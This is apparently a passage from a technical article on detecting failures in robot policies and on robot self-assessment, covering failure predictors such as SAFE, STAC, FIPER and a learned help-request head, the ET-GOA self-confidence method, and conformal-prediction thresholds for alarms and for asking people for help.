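loss = −Σ [y · log(sₜ) + (1 − y) · log(1 − sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the score at step t, between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. A score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss in a failed run, but 2.3 in a successful one. A simpler version scores each step separately and adds up the scores since the start of the run.

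In simulation, the simpler version reached an average AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.81 on tasks from its training and 0.78 on new tasks. The best alternative on new tasks, which compares the VLA's internal numbers with stored examples of success and failure, reached 0.74. The probabilities that a VLA assigns to its own output scored only 0.54 to 0.62. Sampling ten actions at every step and measuring how much they differed scored up to 0.71, but slowed two of the policies by factors of 1.5 and 2.2.

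The researchers also tested a real Franka arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each. The simpler version again did best, but the test required 390 failures, which is tolerable for a laboratory arm but hard to imagine for a robot in a hospital corridor. The predictor scored recorded runs, so no operator took over. In the two real failures illustrated in the paper, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. In simulation, some alarms came early enough that a person might have intervened before the failure.

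New tasks are only one kind of distribution shift. *SAFE* leaves open whether a trained predictor still works when moved from simulation to a real robot, or from one robot to another. Its successor, *SAFECAST* (2026), studies how to detect failures reliably when deployment conditions differ from those in the training data.

### Learning from successes alone

Some researchers train a detector only on successful runs, without any failure data. The detector learns what is normal and raises an alarm when the robot departs from it. This can cause false alarms, because the robot may still succeed in an unfamiliar situation.

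In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for two simulated mobile robots to close a box. Changing the size of the box reduced the policy's success rate from 91% to 41%. Three detectors that compared the camera images with those from successful runs each raised an alarm in every run with a changed box, including the runs in which the policy succeeded.

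The STAC detector looks for signs of failure by comparing the robot's successive action plans. Many policies plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. If a robot plans 16 actions and carries out eight, the second half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. The two plans usually agree when a run is going well, but they conflict if the robot keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

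A policy that samples its actions can also produce two different plans by chance. STAC therefore samples many plans each time and measures the distance between the two distributions. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95% of successful runs stayed below. On the box task, with normal and altered boxes combined, it detected 99% of failures and let 94% of successful runs continue.

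STAC cannot detect a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that steadily moves an object to the wrong place. In tests dominated by such failures, it caught only 44%. The full system, Sentinel, adds a vision-language model, a general AI model that can process images and text. The model uses the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit to classify whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable when a robot has stalled but too slow when it is about to hit something. Sentinel stops the robot if either detector raises an alarm. It caught 93% of the failures in those tests, and the false alarm rate rose by 7%.

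Agia and colleagues also tested a real robot that pushed a chair to a target position. After calibration on ten successful runs, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. STAC alone missed two of the failures. The samples are small, so a detector that caught only 75% of failures in the long run would still catch all ten in about one of every 18 such tests.

An alarm may also come too late to prevent the failure. Agia and colleagues state that they aimed to detect failures as they occur, not before. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the same approach as detecting "impending failures", a stronger claim than the one in the original paper.

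### Requiring two signs of trouble

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) aims to give earlier warnings, again without using failure data. Its system, FIPER, combines a score for how unfamiliar the observations are with a score for how uncertain the actions are.

The observation score uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it converts each observation into a list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers, but only for observations from successful runs. Because the first network's output follows no useful rule, the second can match it only on observations similar to those in its training. The score is the distance between the two outputs:

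observation score = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖

Here g is the random network, f is the trained one, and O is the observation. Both networks take the policy's encoding of the image as input, so the score mainly reflects differences that could affect the policy's actions.

FIPER's action score measures the entropy of the robot's planned positions. At each step, FIPER samples a batch of plans, sorts the positions for each future moment into bins, and calculates how widely they are spread over the bins. It then adds up the results for all the moments.

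The trolley in the middle of the hospital corridor shows why entropy works better than variance. Suppose the robot samples ten plans, five of which pass safely 50 cm to the left of the trolley's centre and five safely 50 cm to the right. The variance is 2,500 cm², but the plans fill only two 10 cm bins, so the entropy is 1 bit. Now suppose the ten plans are spread evenly from 45 cm left to 45 cm right, one in each bin, and some of them run straight into the trolley. The variance falls to 825 cm², which wrongly suggests that this case is safer, while the entropy rises to 3.3 bits.

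FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so that one strange image doesn't set off an alarm. STAC adds up its distances over the whole run so far, which Römer and colleagues found improves accuracy but delays the alarm. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so their totals grow larger even if nothing else distinguishes them. The simpler predictor in *SAFE* also adds up its scores over the run, and some of its measured accuracy may come from this difference in length.

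The system raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds, because unfamiliar scenes and uncertain actions each occur in successful runs. Römer and colleagues argue that a real failure usually involves both at once. They tested this rule on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They compared it with a rule that raises an alarm when either score is high. They also tried three kinds of threshold, all calibrated on 50 successful runs per simulated task and ten per real task.

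| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Average of the two | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Band over the whole run | 72% | 84% | 78% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | One constant value | 59% | 87% | 73% | 45% |
| Both scores are high | Separate value for each step | 91% | 65% | 78% | 30% |
| Either score is high | Band over the whole run | 98% | 18% | 58% | 8% |
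| Either score is high | One constant value | 93% | 43% | 68% | 20% |
| Either score is high | Separate value for each step | 100% | 5% | 53% | 2% |

The last column gives the average alarm time as a share of the maximum run length. The detectors with averages of 2% and 8% stopped nearly every run, whether or not it was failing, so their early alarms are not a sign of good detection.

Comparing the best version of each rule is more useful. When both scores had to be high, FIPER caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the maximum time, and interrupted 35% of successful runs. When one high score was enough, it caught 93% at the 20% mark and interrupted 57%. On a delivery with a ten-minute limit, the second rule would raise the alarm after about two minutes instead of three, but it would interrupt 22 more of every 100 successful runs. Römer and colleagues recommend this more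 sensitive rule where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive objects.

Even the stricter rule would burden an operator with many false alarms. If 900 of 1,000 monitored deliveries would succeed without intervention, the rule would catch 91 of the 100 failures but also interrupt 315 of the successes, so more than three in four alarms would be false. That proportion may be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately altered many of the test scenes.

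Sentinel stops the robot when either of its two detectors raises an alarm. This rule works in Sentinel because each detector rarely interrupts a successful run and the two catch different failures. It works poorly in FIPER because each of FIPER's scores, used alone, interrupts far too many successful runs.

In the same tests, FIPER averaged 78% accuracy, against 68% for STAC, and its alarms came earlier. This ranking needs some caution because STAC's results differ between studies. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, STAC scored over 90% in the study by Agia and colleagues but only 71% in that by Römer and colleagues, which used the earlier study's altered scenes. The later study averaged over ten threshold settings and chose each method's window length and threshold type for a combination of accuracy and speed, which probably explains part of the difference between STAC's two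 scores. It also made these choices on the same five tasks it used for the comparison, so the results for all the methods are likely to be somewhat optimistic.

### Labels from repeated attempts

A label for a whole run cannot show how the robot's chances of success changed during it. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (Sun, Li and Tian, 2026) labels individual moments instead. Sun, Li and Tian left the policy, Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5, unchanged and added a small network, the CALL head, that predicts when the policy needs help. The help comes from GPT-6 Astra, a much larger general-purpose AI model, rather than from a person. All the experiments took place in the LIBERO simulator.

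To label a moment, the researchers restore the saved state of the simulator and let the policy continue from there M times. If it completes the task in K of those trials, the label is:

need for help = 1 − K/M

If the policy succeeds in two of five trials, for example, the label is 0.6. The CALL head learns to predict this label, which is one minus the policy's competency at that moment. The training set contained 5,055 labelled states, some from a dataset of failures and others from runs that were going normally. The trials must all start from exactly the same state, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real hospital corridor, where the same people would have to return to the same places. For a real robot, the labels would therefore have to come from a simulator accurate enough to reproduce the policy's failures.

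The head takes little compute to run. Its input is 3,116 numbers, nearly all of which the policy has already computed to choose its actions. They describe the scene and instruction, the planned actions, and the robot's position. Of the 40 test tasks, 37 each had their own head and the rest used two more general heads, so the results do not show how well a single head would handle many tasks.

The policy plans a new sequence after every five actions, and the head outputs a score each time. The robot calls Astra if at least four of the last five scores reach a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 would trigger a call. A single score above a second, higher threshold triggers a call immediately. After a call, the robot normally waits for six more plans before it can make another.

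When the system calls Astra, it deletes the policy's remaining planned actions and sends Astra the camera images, the instruction, the robot's state, the policy's proposal and a history of the run. Astra can return control to the policy immediately or send 30 to 50 small corrections. After the robot carries these out, Astra receives new images and either continues or returns control.

Sun and colleagues tested the policy alone and the combined system on 200 episodes each, five per task. The policy alone succeeded in 191 episodes (95.5%) and the combined system in 195 (97.5%). The whole gain came from LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks, where successes rose from 43 to 47 out of 50.

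A gain of four episodes in 200 is weak evidence that Astra helps. The system failed nine times without Astra and five times with it. If Astra made no difference, each of these 14 failures would be equally likely to come from either system, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time.

The head passed control to Astra in 61 episodes (30.5%). In 48 of them, Astra returned control without acting, and the policy completed the task every time. Astra acted in the other 13, of which eight succeeded and five failed. To test the policy alone, the researchers restarted it five times from each of the 13 states just before Astra's first action, and it succeeded in 51% of the trials. At that rate, the policy would have completed six or seven of the 13 episodes by itself, so Astra's actions may have saved only one or two.

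The researchers did the same for 59 of the states at which the head first requested help, and the policy alone failed in 22.4% of the trials, compared with 4.5% of whole episodes. The head does detect moments of higher risk, but the policy would probably have succeeded without help after most of its requests. This was clearest in a set of tasks that involved picking up different objects. The policy alone completed all 50 episodes, yet the head requested help in 19 of the 50 episodes with the combined system. Sun and colleagues suggest that the head's training data for these easy tasks contained too many failures.

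The results from the restarted runs may not be entirely reliable. In one of the longer tasks, the head sent Astra a request in all five episodes, Astra never acted, and the policy succeeded each time. When the researchers restarted the policy from the states where the head had made its first request, it succeeded in only 3 of 25 trials. If its true chance of success were 12%, five successes in a row would be extremely unlikely. The restarted runs probably differed from the original ones in some way that made the task harder. If so, more than 77.6% of the requests may have been unnecessary.

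The calls also slowed the robot, because it had to wait for Astra even when Astra detected no problem. The combined system ran at 2.6 actions per second over all episodes, compared with 7.8 in episodes without a call and 8.3 for the policy alone.

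## How does the robot reassess itself while it works?

Like the calls to Astra, repeated forecasts of success slow the robot down, because each one takes a lot of computing.

### Why the first forecast goes out of date

The hospital robot's 92% forecast at the pharmacy door didn't account for the folded beds or the wet floor, so it no longer applies once the robot meets them. The failure predictor's alarm doesn't provide a new forecast.

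The whole forecast simulates 200 deliveries of up to 6,000 steps each, which takes up to 1.2 million predictions. If the robot repeated the forecast every second for ten minutes, it would need about 360 million predictions, even with less of the route left to simulate each time.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a method that needs less computation, Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment (ET-GOA). The robot stores the predictions from its first forecast, compares each new observation with them, and runs a new forecast only when they disagree. In the paper's simulations, a comparison took 0.003 seconds and a full forecast took 46 seconds, even with only ten rollouts. Repeating that forecast for every second of a one-minute drive would have taken about 46 minutes.

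ET-GOA computes two of the five factors in the Colorado framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Model quality measures how well the world model's predictions match what the robot observes, and the outcome score compares the predicted results with a standard that the user sets. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2022) developed this form of the outcome score in *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An earlier scheme, from 2015, required human experts to assign confidence values in advance for every situation. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) explains that the framework removes that need by computing the scores from the robot's own models.

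### The algorithm line by line

The robot runs the first five lines before it sets off and the rest during the task:

1. Take the world model, the task, the outcome limits, the surprise threshold δ and the list of variables to monitor.
2. Simulate the task from the current state.
3. Store the predicted states for every time step.
4. Compute the outcome score from these predictions.
5. Report the score to the operator.
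6. Repeat the lines below at every time step until the task ends.
7. Observe the current state.
8. Look up the stored prediction for this time step.
9. Compute the surprise index of each monitored variable and keep the lowest.
10. If the lowest value is below δ, carry out lines 11 to 14.
11. Simulate the rest of the task from the observed state.
12. Replace the stored predictions with the new ones.
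13. Compute a new outcome score.
14. Report the new score to the operator.
15. If the lowest value is not below δ, keep the old forecast.
16. Go on to the next time step.

The stored prediction in line 8 is a distribution, because the rollouts put the robot in slightly different places at the same moment. The surprise index in line 9 is the total probability of everything that the model considers less likely than the actual observation. It is 1 if the robot is exactly where the model most expects it and close to 0 if its position is very surprising. Conlon and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the predictions for each variable, which gives:

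surprise index = 2 · [1 − Φ(|x − μ| / σ)]

Here x is the observed value, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the forecast puts the hospital robot 48 m along the corridor after one minute, with a standard deviation of 1 m. If it is at 47.5 m, the index is 0.62. If it is at 45.5 m, the index is 0.01, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the robot runs a new forecast.

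The robot keeps the lowest index because one badly wrong variable can ruin the task. If the indices for forward position, sideways position and battery level are 0.62, 0.71 and 0.03, their average of 0.45 would hide the battery problem. However, each extra variable adds false triggers. Even when the predictions are exactly right, each index falls below 0.05 in one check out of 20. With three independent variables, at least one index falls below 0.05 in about 14% of checks.

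In the simulations, the researchers set a minimum spread of 1 m for the predicted positions, because if all ten rollouts were nearly identical, even a tiny deviation would look surprising. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot must be about 2 m from its predicted position to trigger a new forecast. If the hospital robot is driving at 0.8 m/s, the gap reaches 2 m about 2.5 seconds after it stops suddenly, or about 25 seconds after it loses a tenth of its speed.

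### The outcome formula

Lines 4 and 13 turn the rollouts into a score. The formula ranks outcomes so that a higher z is better, and z* is the worst acceptable outcome. It then divides the upper partial moment (UPM), which adds up the margins of the acceptable outcomes, by the lower partial moment (LPM), which adds up the shortfalls of the others. Each term is weighted by its probability P:

UPM/LPM = Σ (z − z* + 1) · P(z) / Σ (z* − z) · P(z)

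The upper sum runs over outcomes at or above z*, and the lower sum over those below it. A sigmoid function should then convert the ratio into a score between 0 and 1. The article prints this step as:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−UPM/LPM))

Suppose the limit is 60 seconds, and two of ten rollouts finish 10 seconds early while eight finish 10 seconds late. The upper sum is 11 × 0.2 = 2.2 and the lower sum is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the ratio is 0.275 and the score is 0.57. On the article's scale this counts as "fair confidence", although the robot would be late in eight runs out of ten.

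The formula printed in the article can't be the one the researchers used. A ratio of two positive sums is never negative, so its sigmoid is never below 0.5. But the robot reports "very bad confidence", which requires a score below 0.25, and its score falls almost to zero when a wall blocks the path. The article also describes the ratio as ranging from negative to positive infinity, which is true only of its logarithm.

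The earlier work on the framework points the same way. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, mention a "logistically transformed" ratio without giving the equation. The longer paper by Israelsen and colleagues does give it, and applies the sigmoid to the logarithm of the ratio, on a scale from −1 to 1. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, with the steepness set to its basic value, this becomes:

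score = UPM / (UPM + LPM)

The example then scores 2.2/10.2, or 0.22, which is "very bad confidence". The article almost certainly left out the logarithm in print.

The "+1" in the upper sum causes a separate difficulty. Israelsen and colleagues define this version of the ratio for outcomes sorted into numbered classes, where the extra 1 gives some weight to an outcome exactly at the limit. If z is a time, the score depends on the unit:

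| Two rollouts 10 seconds early, eight 10 seconds late | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Formula as printed, in seconds | 0.57 | Fair |
| With the logarithm, in seconds | 0.22 | Very bad |
| With the logarithm, in minutes | 0.64 | Good |
| With the logarithm and without the "+1", in any unit | 0.20 | Very bad |

Even the corrected score is not a probability of success, because it also depends on the size of each margin. If nine rollouts finish 2 seconds early and one finishes 60 seconds late, the score is 0.31, or "bad", even though 90% of the runs are on time. If one finishes 40 seconds early and nine finish 1 second late, the score is 0.82, or "very good", even though 90% of the runs are late. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that likely small gains with an unlikely large loss can score the same as likely small losses with an unlikely large gain. For tasks that either succeed or fail,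 they recommend ignoring the margins and dividing the probability of success by the probability of failure. The corrected sigmoid then returns the success rate, so the hospital robot's first score would be 0.92.

Ten rollouts are also very few. A robot that fails one time in ten will have no failures in about 35% of batches of this size, and will then get a perfect score of 1.

### What the experiments measured

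Conlon and colleagues first tested whether the surprise index responds to the right events. A simulated wheeled robot followed fixed waypoints through a 4 by 10 m space. In one condition, it crossed an area that halved its speed and added random motion, and its world model included this area. In another, it crossed the same area, but the world model left it out. In the last, a wall missing from the model blocked the path. The researchers then repeated the test on a real Clearpath Jackal robot, with sandbags for the rough area and a cardboard box for the wall. The table gives model quality, the lowest surprise index at each step, averaged over 20 runs per condition.

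| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate world model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Unexpected disturbance to motion | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected blocked path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The ordering is the same in both settings, and the differences are statistically significant. But the values for the accurate model are suspiciously high. If predictions have the right spread, the surprise index of a single variable averages 0.5, and the lowest index among several variables has an even lower average. An average near 0.9 means that the predicted spread was much wider than the real one, probably because of the 1 m minimum. The wide spread reduces false triggers but makes the robot slower to notice small changes. The average of 0.60 on the sandbags suggests that a low threshold would often miss a disturbance of that size.

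The next experiment, in simulation only, put the rough area and the wall on the same route and tried seven values of the threshold δ from 0 to 1. At 0 the robot never updates its first forecast, and at 1 it runs a new one at almost every check. As δ rose, the error in the outcome score fell (a correlation of −0.75) and the share of time spent on assessment rose (0.86). Conlon and colleagues found that a δ close to zero gave a good balance between the two.

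The "error" here is the difference from a full forecast repeated at every time step, so the experiment measures how closely occasional forecasts match continuous ones. It doesn't measure whether either correctly predicted the robot's arrival. The tests on the real robot didn't either, because they measured only model quality.

### A person takes over

Conlon and colleagues also ran ten demonstrations with the real robot in which a person did take over. The supervisor, who was the article's first author, watched the robot's camera feed and confidence reports and could drive it with a PlayStation controller. The outcome limit was 100 seconds, including assessment time, and δ was 0.05.

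Each time, someone placed a box in the robot's path. The robot stopped, as its programming required, and added the box to its world model. In the stored predictions it was still moving, so the surprise index fell and triggered a new forecast. The robot reported "very bad confidence", and the supervisor drove it around the box and returned control to it. Another forecast produced "very good confidence", the supervisor let the robot continue, and it reached its goal.

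This shows that the whole chain can work on a real robot, but not that the reports improved the supervisor's decisions. He had helped design the system, the problem was easy to see because the robot was stationary with a box in front of its camera, and there was no comparison with a supervisor who received no reports. The algorithm only reports a score, so the supervisor always decided whether to take over.

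A conventional planner chose the robot's waypoints, and a simple controller steered between them. No part of the control system was learned, and the researchers switched off replanning and obstacle avoidance. The world model was Webots, a hand-built simulator, with a copy of the robot and its known obstacles. Visual tags on the obstacles made them easy to identify, and a camera system in the laboratory supplied the robot's exact position.

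### With a learned policy and world model

The earlier delivery simulation by Conlon and colleagues did use learned policies, trained by reinforcement learning on an empty 50-by-50 grid. The world model was a copy of the simulator containing only the known obstacles. The robot monitored the number of craters and dust zones within ten squares, so it could reassess before reaching them. It then chose the highest-scoring of three destinations without involving a person.

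In tests of 100 deliveries per condition, the robot that reassessed itself completed significantly more deliveries than one that assessed itself only at the start when obstacles moved during the task. There was no significant difference when the obstacles stayed in place. The reassessing robot's confidence also rose when obstacles disappeared, because favorable changes can be as unexpected as unfavorable ones. An operator could use the reported confidence to decide when to give control back to the robot.

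After a reassessment is triggered, a learned world model is harder to update than a simulator such as Webots. In Webots, the robot can add a box at the position its camera measured. With a neural network, it can do this only if the developers made obstacles part of the network's input. Otherwise, the robot can restart the forecast from its new position, but the model will still contain the same mistake.

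Suppose the hospital robot's route is 400 m long and it normally drives at 0.8 m/s. It should arrive after 500 seconds, well within the ten-minute limit. Halfway along, at 250 seconds, it reaches a wet floor that halves its speed for the rest of the route. The surprise index soon falls and the robot runs a new forecast. Its model was trained on dry floors, so it predicts normal speed for the remaining distance and again forecasts an on-time arrival. A few seconds later, the robot is behind its predictions again.

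The forecast arrival time exceeds ten minutes only after the robot has spent 200 seconds on the wet floor, with 120 m still to go. Until then, the operator would have received reassuring reports, although the robot will actually arrive after 750 seconds. A robot whose observations repeatedly fail to match its forecast, even after it restarts the forecast, should therefore ask for help whatever the score.

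Drift in a learned world model can also trigger new forecasts late in a delivery, even though nothing in the hospital has changed. A model whose predictions are too spread out will rarely trigger one. Israelsen and colleagues call it an open challenge to test how well such neural-network models fit reality. The drone study by Conlon and colleagues used a learned world model, but a planner chose the actions, so none of the three studies tested this trigger with both a learned world model and a learned controller.

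### Failures that the model predicts

The surprise index compares real events with the model's predictions, so it doesn't detect a poor policy that fails as predicted. If the hospital robot's policy nearly always gets stuck at the lift, accurate rollouts will show this, and the first score will be low. When the real robot then gets stuck too, it issues no new report, so an operator who overlooked the first one receives no further warning.

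The same thing can happen when the first forecast is reasonably good. Suppose three of ten rollouts get stuck at a lift 10 m from the pharmacy, while the other seven reach 40 m after 50 seconds. The forecast success rate is 70%. If the real robot gets stuck, its chance of success falls almost to zero. But the stored positions have a mean of 31 m and a standard deviation of about 14 m, so the surprise index at 10 m is about 0.13, which is too high to trigger a new forecast at a threshold of 0.05.

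Waiting doesn't help, because the standard deviation grows as fast as the distance between the two groups, so the index stays at 0.13. With a normal distribution, the robot would miss any such failure that occurs in more than about a fifth of its rollouts. Repeating the forecast at fixed intervals, as well as after surprises, would detect that the robot is stuck. A failure predictor might also detect this.

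A low outcome score also doesn't distinguish a hard task from a poor policy. Israelsen and colleagues show this with their delivery truck on a road network with several escape routes. The truck did well with a fully computed policy, but when the computation stopped too early, every simulated run ended with a negative reward. The outcome score was then −1, the lowest possible, which correctly predicted failure but didn't show that a better policy would have succeeded.

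The framework's solver-quality factor compares the policy's simulated rewards with those of a trusted reference method. The reference may be too slow to run during operation, so Israelsen and colleagues train another model offline to predict the reference's rewards on a new task. In their later test, which ran the reference directly, planning six to ten steps ahead worked about equally well on a network of 13 intersections. On a network of 45, planning seven or ten steps ahead did far worse than the reference, which planned 25 steps ahead. An operator can make up for a policy like that by taking over, but can't help if nobody could complete the route in time.

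## How is the confidence threshold chosen, and what does it guarantee?

The hospital robot asks for help when its forecast falls below 85% or when its failure predictor's score rises above a limit. Developers have to choose both numbers, and each choice trades false alarms against missed failures. Suppose they replay 100 successful and 20 failed deliveries through the failure predictor. With the limit at 0.5, it raises an alarm in 18 of the failures but also in 30 of the successes. At 0.7 it raises an alarm in 14 failures and 10 successes, and at 0.9 in 6 failures and one success. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the false-alarm rate from 30% to 1% but increases the missed-failure rate from 10% to 70%, and lowering both rates would require a score that better separates failures from successes.

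Developers who know how much harm false alarms and missed failures cause can choose a threshold by weighing one against the other. Many failure predictors instead fix the false-alarm rate, because this requires data only from successful runs. The usual method is conformal prediction, which uses a set of past scores to calculate a threshold with a stated error rate. Agia explains that this method makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed and works with few runs.

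### From past scores to a threshold

The common version is called split conformal prediction because it keeps the calibration runs apart from the training runs:

1. Freeze the policy and the failure predictor.
2. Run the policy on new tasks and keep the n successful runs.
3. Note the highest score that each run reached.
4. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
5. Choose a false-alarm rate α and compute the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
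6. Use the kth smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a later run exceeds it.

With 50 successful runs and a target of 5%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to k = 49. The threshold is the 49th smallest score, which is the second highest.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The run causes a false alarm only if that score takes one of the top two places, so the probability is 2/51, or 3.9%. The ordinary 95th percentile would be the 48th score, which gives 3/51, or 5.9%, above the target. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector that represents the scene as a graph of objects, uses the ordinary percentile and therefore calls its error rate approximate.

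With 19 runs, k is 19 and the threshold is the highest score. With 18 runs, k is still 19, which is more than the number of scores, so no finite threshold gives the 5% guarantee. Small calibration sets are common on real robots. Römer and colleagues had ten successful runs for each of their two real tasks, too few to guarantee a target below 1/11, or 9.1%. They averaged their results over ten targets from 10% down to 1%, so on the real tasks the guarantee could hold only for the 10% target.

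### What the guarantee covers

The procedure guarantees the following:

P(highest score of a new successful run > threshold) ≤ α

This probability is an average over calibration sets as well as over new runs. A hospital has only one calibration set, and the threshold it gives may produce more false alarms than the average. With 50 runs and the 49th score as the threshold, the true false-alarm rate is above 5% for about 28% of calibration sets, and above 10% for about 3% of them.

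A stricter rank gives a guarantee for the developers' particular calibration set. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) chooses the rank from a binomial distribution so that the error rate stays within α with a stated confidence. For 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, developers need at least 59 successful runs, and with exactly 59 they must use the highest score as the threshold.

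Neither version limits missed failures. If the failure predictor produced a random number for each run, conformal prediction would still keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, but the robot would miss about 95% of its failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their bound applies only to successful runs, and that a similar bound for failures would require failure data.

Developers with failed runs can use the same counting method to limit missed failures. Suppose they have 19 failed runs and record the highest score in each. If they raise an alarm whenever a new run's score reaches the lowest of those 19 values, they will miss at most 5% of similar failures on average. If this threshold is lower than the one from the successful runs, no single threshold meets both targets, and the developers need a better predictor or a looser target.

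### One score for each run

Step 3 reduces each run to one number because an operator experiences false alarms per delivery. Suppose the developers instead calibrated each step separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate at every step. Over 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a good run would be:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

If the steps were independent, the robot would interrupt 99.4% of its successful runs. Real scores change gradually, so neighbouring steps aren't independent and the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. Using a separate threshold for each step, which the guarantee doesn't cover, FIPER interrupted 35% of successful runs.

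FIPER's other two thresholds do use one number per run, but they interrupted 13% and 16% of successful runs, against an average target of 5.5%. Many of these runs came from scenes the researchers had altered, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Römer and colleagues also trained the observation score on the same runs they used for calibration. A network usually matches its training runs more closely than new ones, which makes the calibration scores, and so the threshold, too low. The researchers note that the guarantee strictly needs separate runs, but they found that using the same runs for both worked well in their experiments.

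The false-alarm rate also depends on how scores are combined. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores are high, so its false-alarm rate can't exceed that of either score alone. If a robot instead raises an alarm when either of two scores is high, and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate can reach 10%. To keep the combined rate to 5%, the developers would have to calibrate each score to 2.5%, which takes at least 39 successful runs instead of 19.

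### Constant and time-varying thresholds

The simplest threshold stays constant throughout the run, but the score often changes even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the hospital robot's score normally peaks at 0.6 in the lift and stays below 0.2 in the corridor. A constant threshold must be above 0.6 to avoid false alarms in the lift, so the robot won't react if the score jumps to 0.5 in the corridor.

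A time-varying threshold can follow this pattern. The developers divide the calibration runs into two groups. From the first, they compute the average score μ(t) at each time t. For each run in the second group, they find the largest distance from that average at any time, and apply the rank formula to these distances to get a width b:

threshold at time t = μ(t) + b

Each run in the second group contributes one number, so the guarantee still applies to whole runs. *SAFECAST* and *Robot-WATCHDOG* both use this kind of threshold. The method needs more data, because the runs in the first group don't count towards the 19 runs that a 5% target requires.

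A time-varying threshold also relies on normal runs reaching the same stage at about the same time. If the robot waits two extra minutes for the lift, the threshold will already have dropped to the corridor level when the usual lift scores occur, and the robot will raise a false alarm. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because new conditions can change how fast the robot works. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also uses a constant threshold, but sets it separately for each task.

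### When the new run is different

The counting argument requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which means that every ordering of the 51 scores is equally likely. If the scores were shuffled, nobody could tell from the numbers which one was new.

A wet floor breaks exchangeability. It may raise the scores even in deliveries that succeed, and the new run would then land in the top two places much more often than two times in 51. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists other causes, including hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the operator's behaviour. A new version of the policy also breaks exchangeability. If a change lowers the scores instead, false alarms become rarer but the robot may miss more failures.

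*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a formula for how much a shift can weaken such a guarantee. The method uses a person's feedback to learn where a policy makes errors. Its error limit grows with the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any one event:

new limit = α + N/(N + 1) · (2d − d²)

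With a 5% limit, N = 50 calibration examples and d = 0.1, the new limit is about 24%. For a threshold on each run's highest score, a simpler argument gives a limit of 15%, because the shift can raise the probability of any event by at most ten percentage points. Developers rarely know d before they have collected runs in the new conditions, so neither limit is much use in advance. A shift that leaves the distribution of errors unchanged does not weaken the guarantee. The paper gives the example of a robot that starts farther from the obstacles.

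### KnowNo and the decision to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used conformal prediction to decide whether a robot should act on an instruction or ask for clarification. Its system, KnowNo, has a large language model (LLM) propose four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The LLM then answers a multiple-choice question over the five options, and the probability it assigns to each one is that option's confidence score.

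Suppose a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The LLM might give the plastic bowl a probability of 0.5, the metal bowl 0.3, and the other three options a combined 0.2. KnowNo keeps every option above a calibrated minimum. If the minimum is 0.25, both bowls remain and the robot asks the person to choose. If only one option remained, the robot would act without asking.

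To set the minimum, the researchers collected 400 scenarios and labelled the correct option in each, which took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. They scored each scenario as one minus the LLM's probability for the correct option. Applying the rank formula to these scores gives a value q, and the minimum is 1 − q. With this minimum, the correct option is kept at least as often as the target requires. For a task with several steps, they used the LLM's lowest confidence in a correct option at any step, for the same reason that a failure predictor uses the highest score in a run. They also adjusted the rank so that the guarantee held with 99% confidence for the particular calibration set they had collected.

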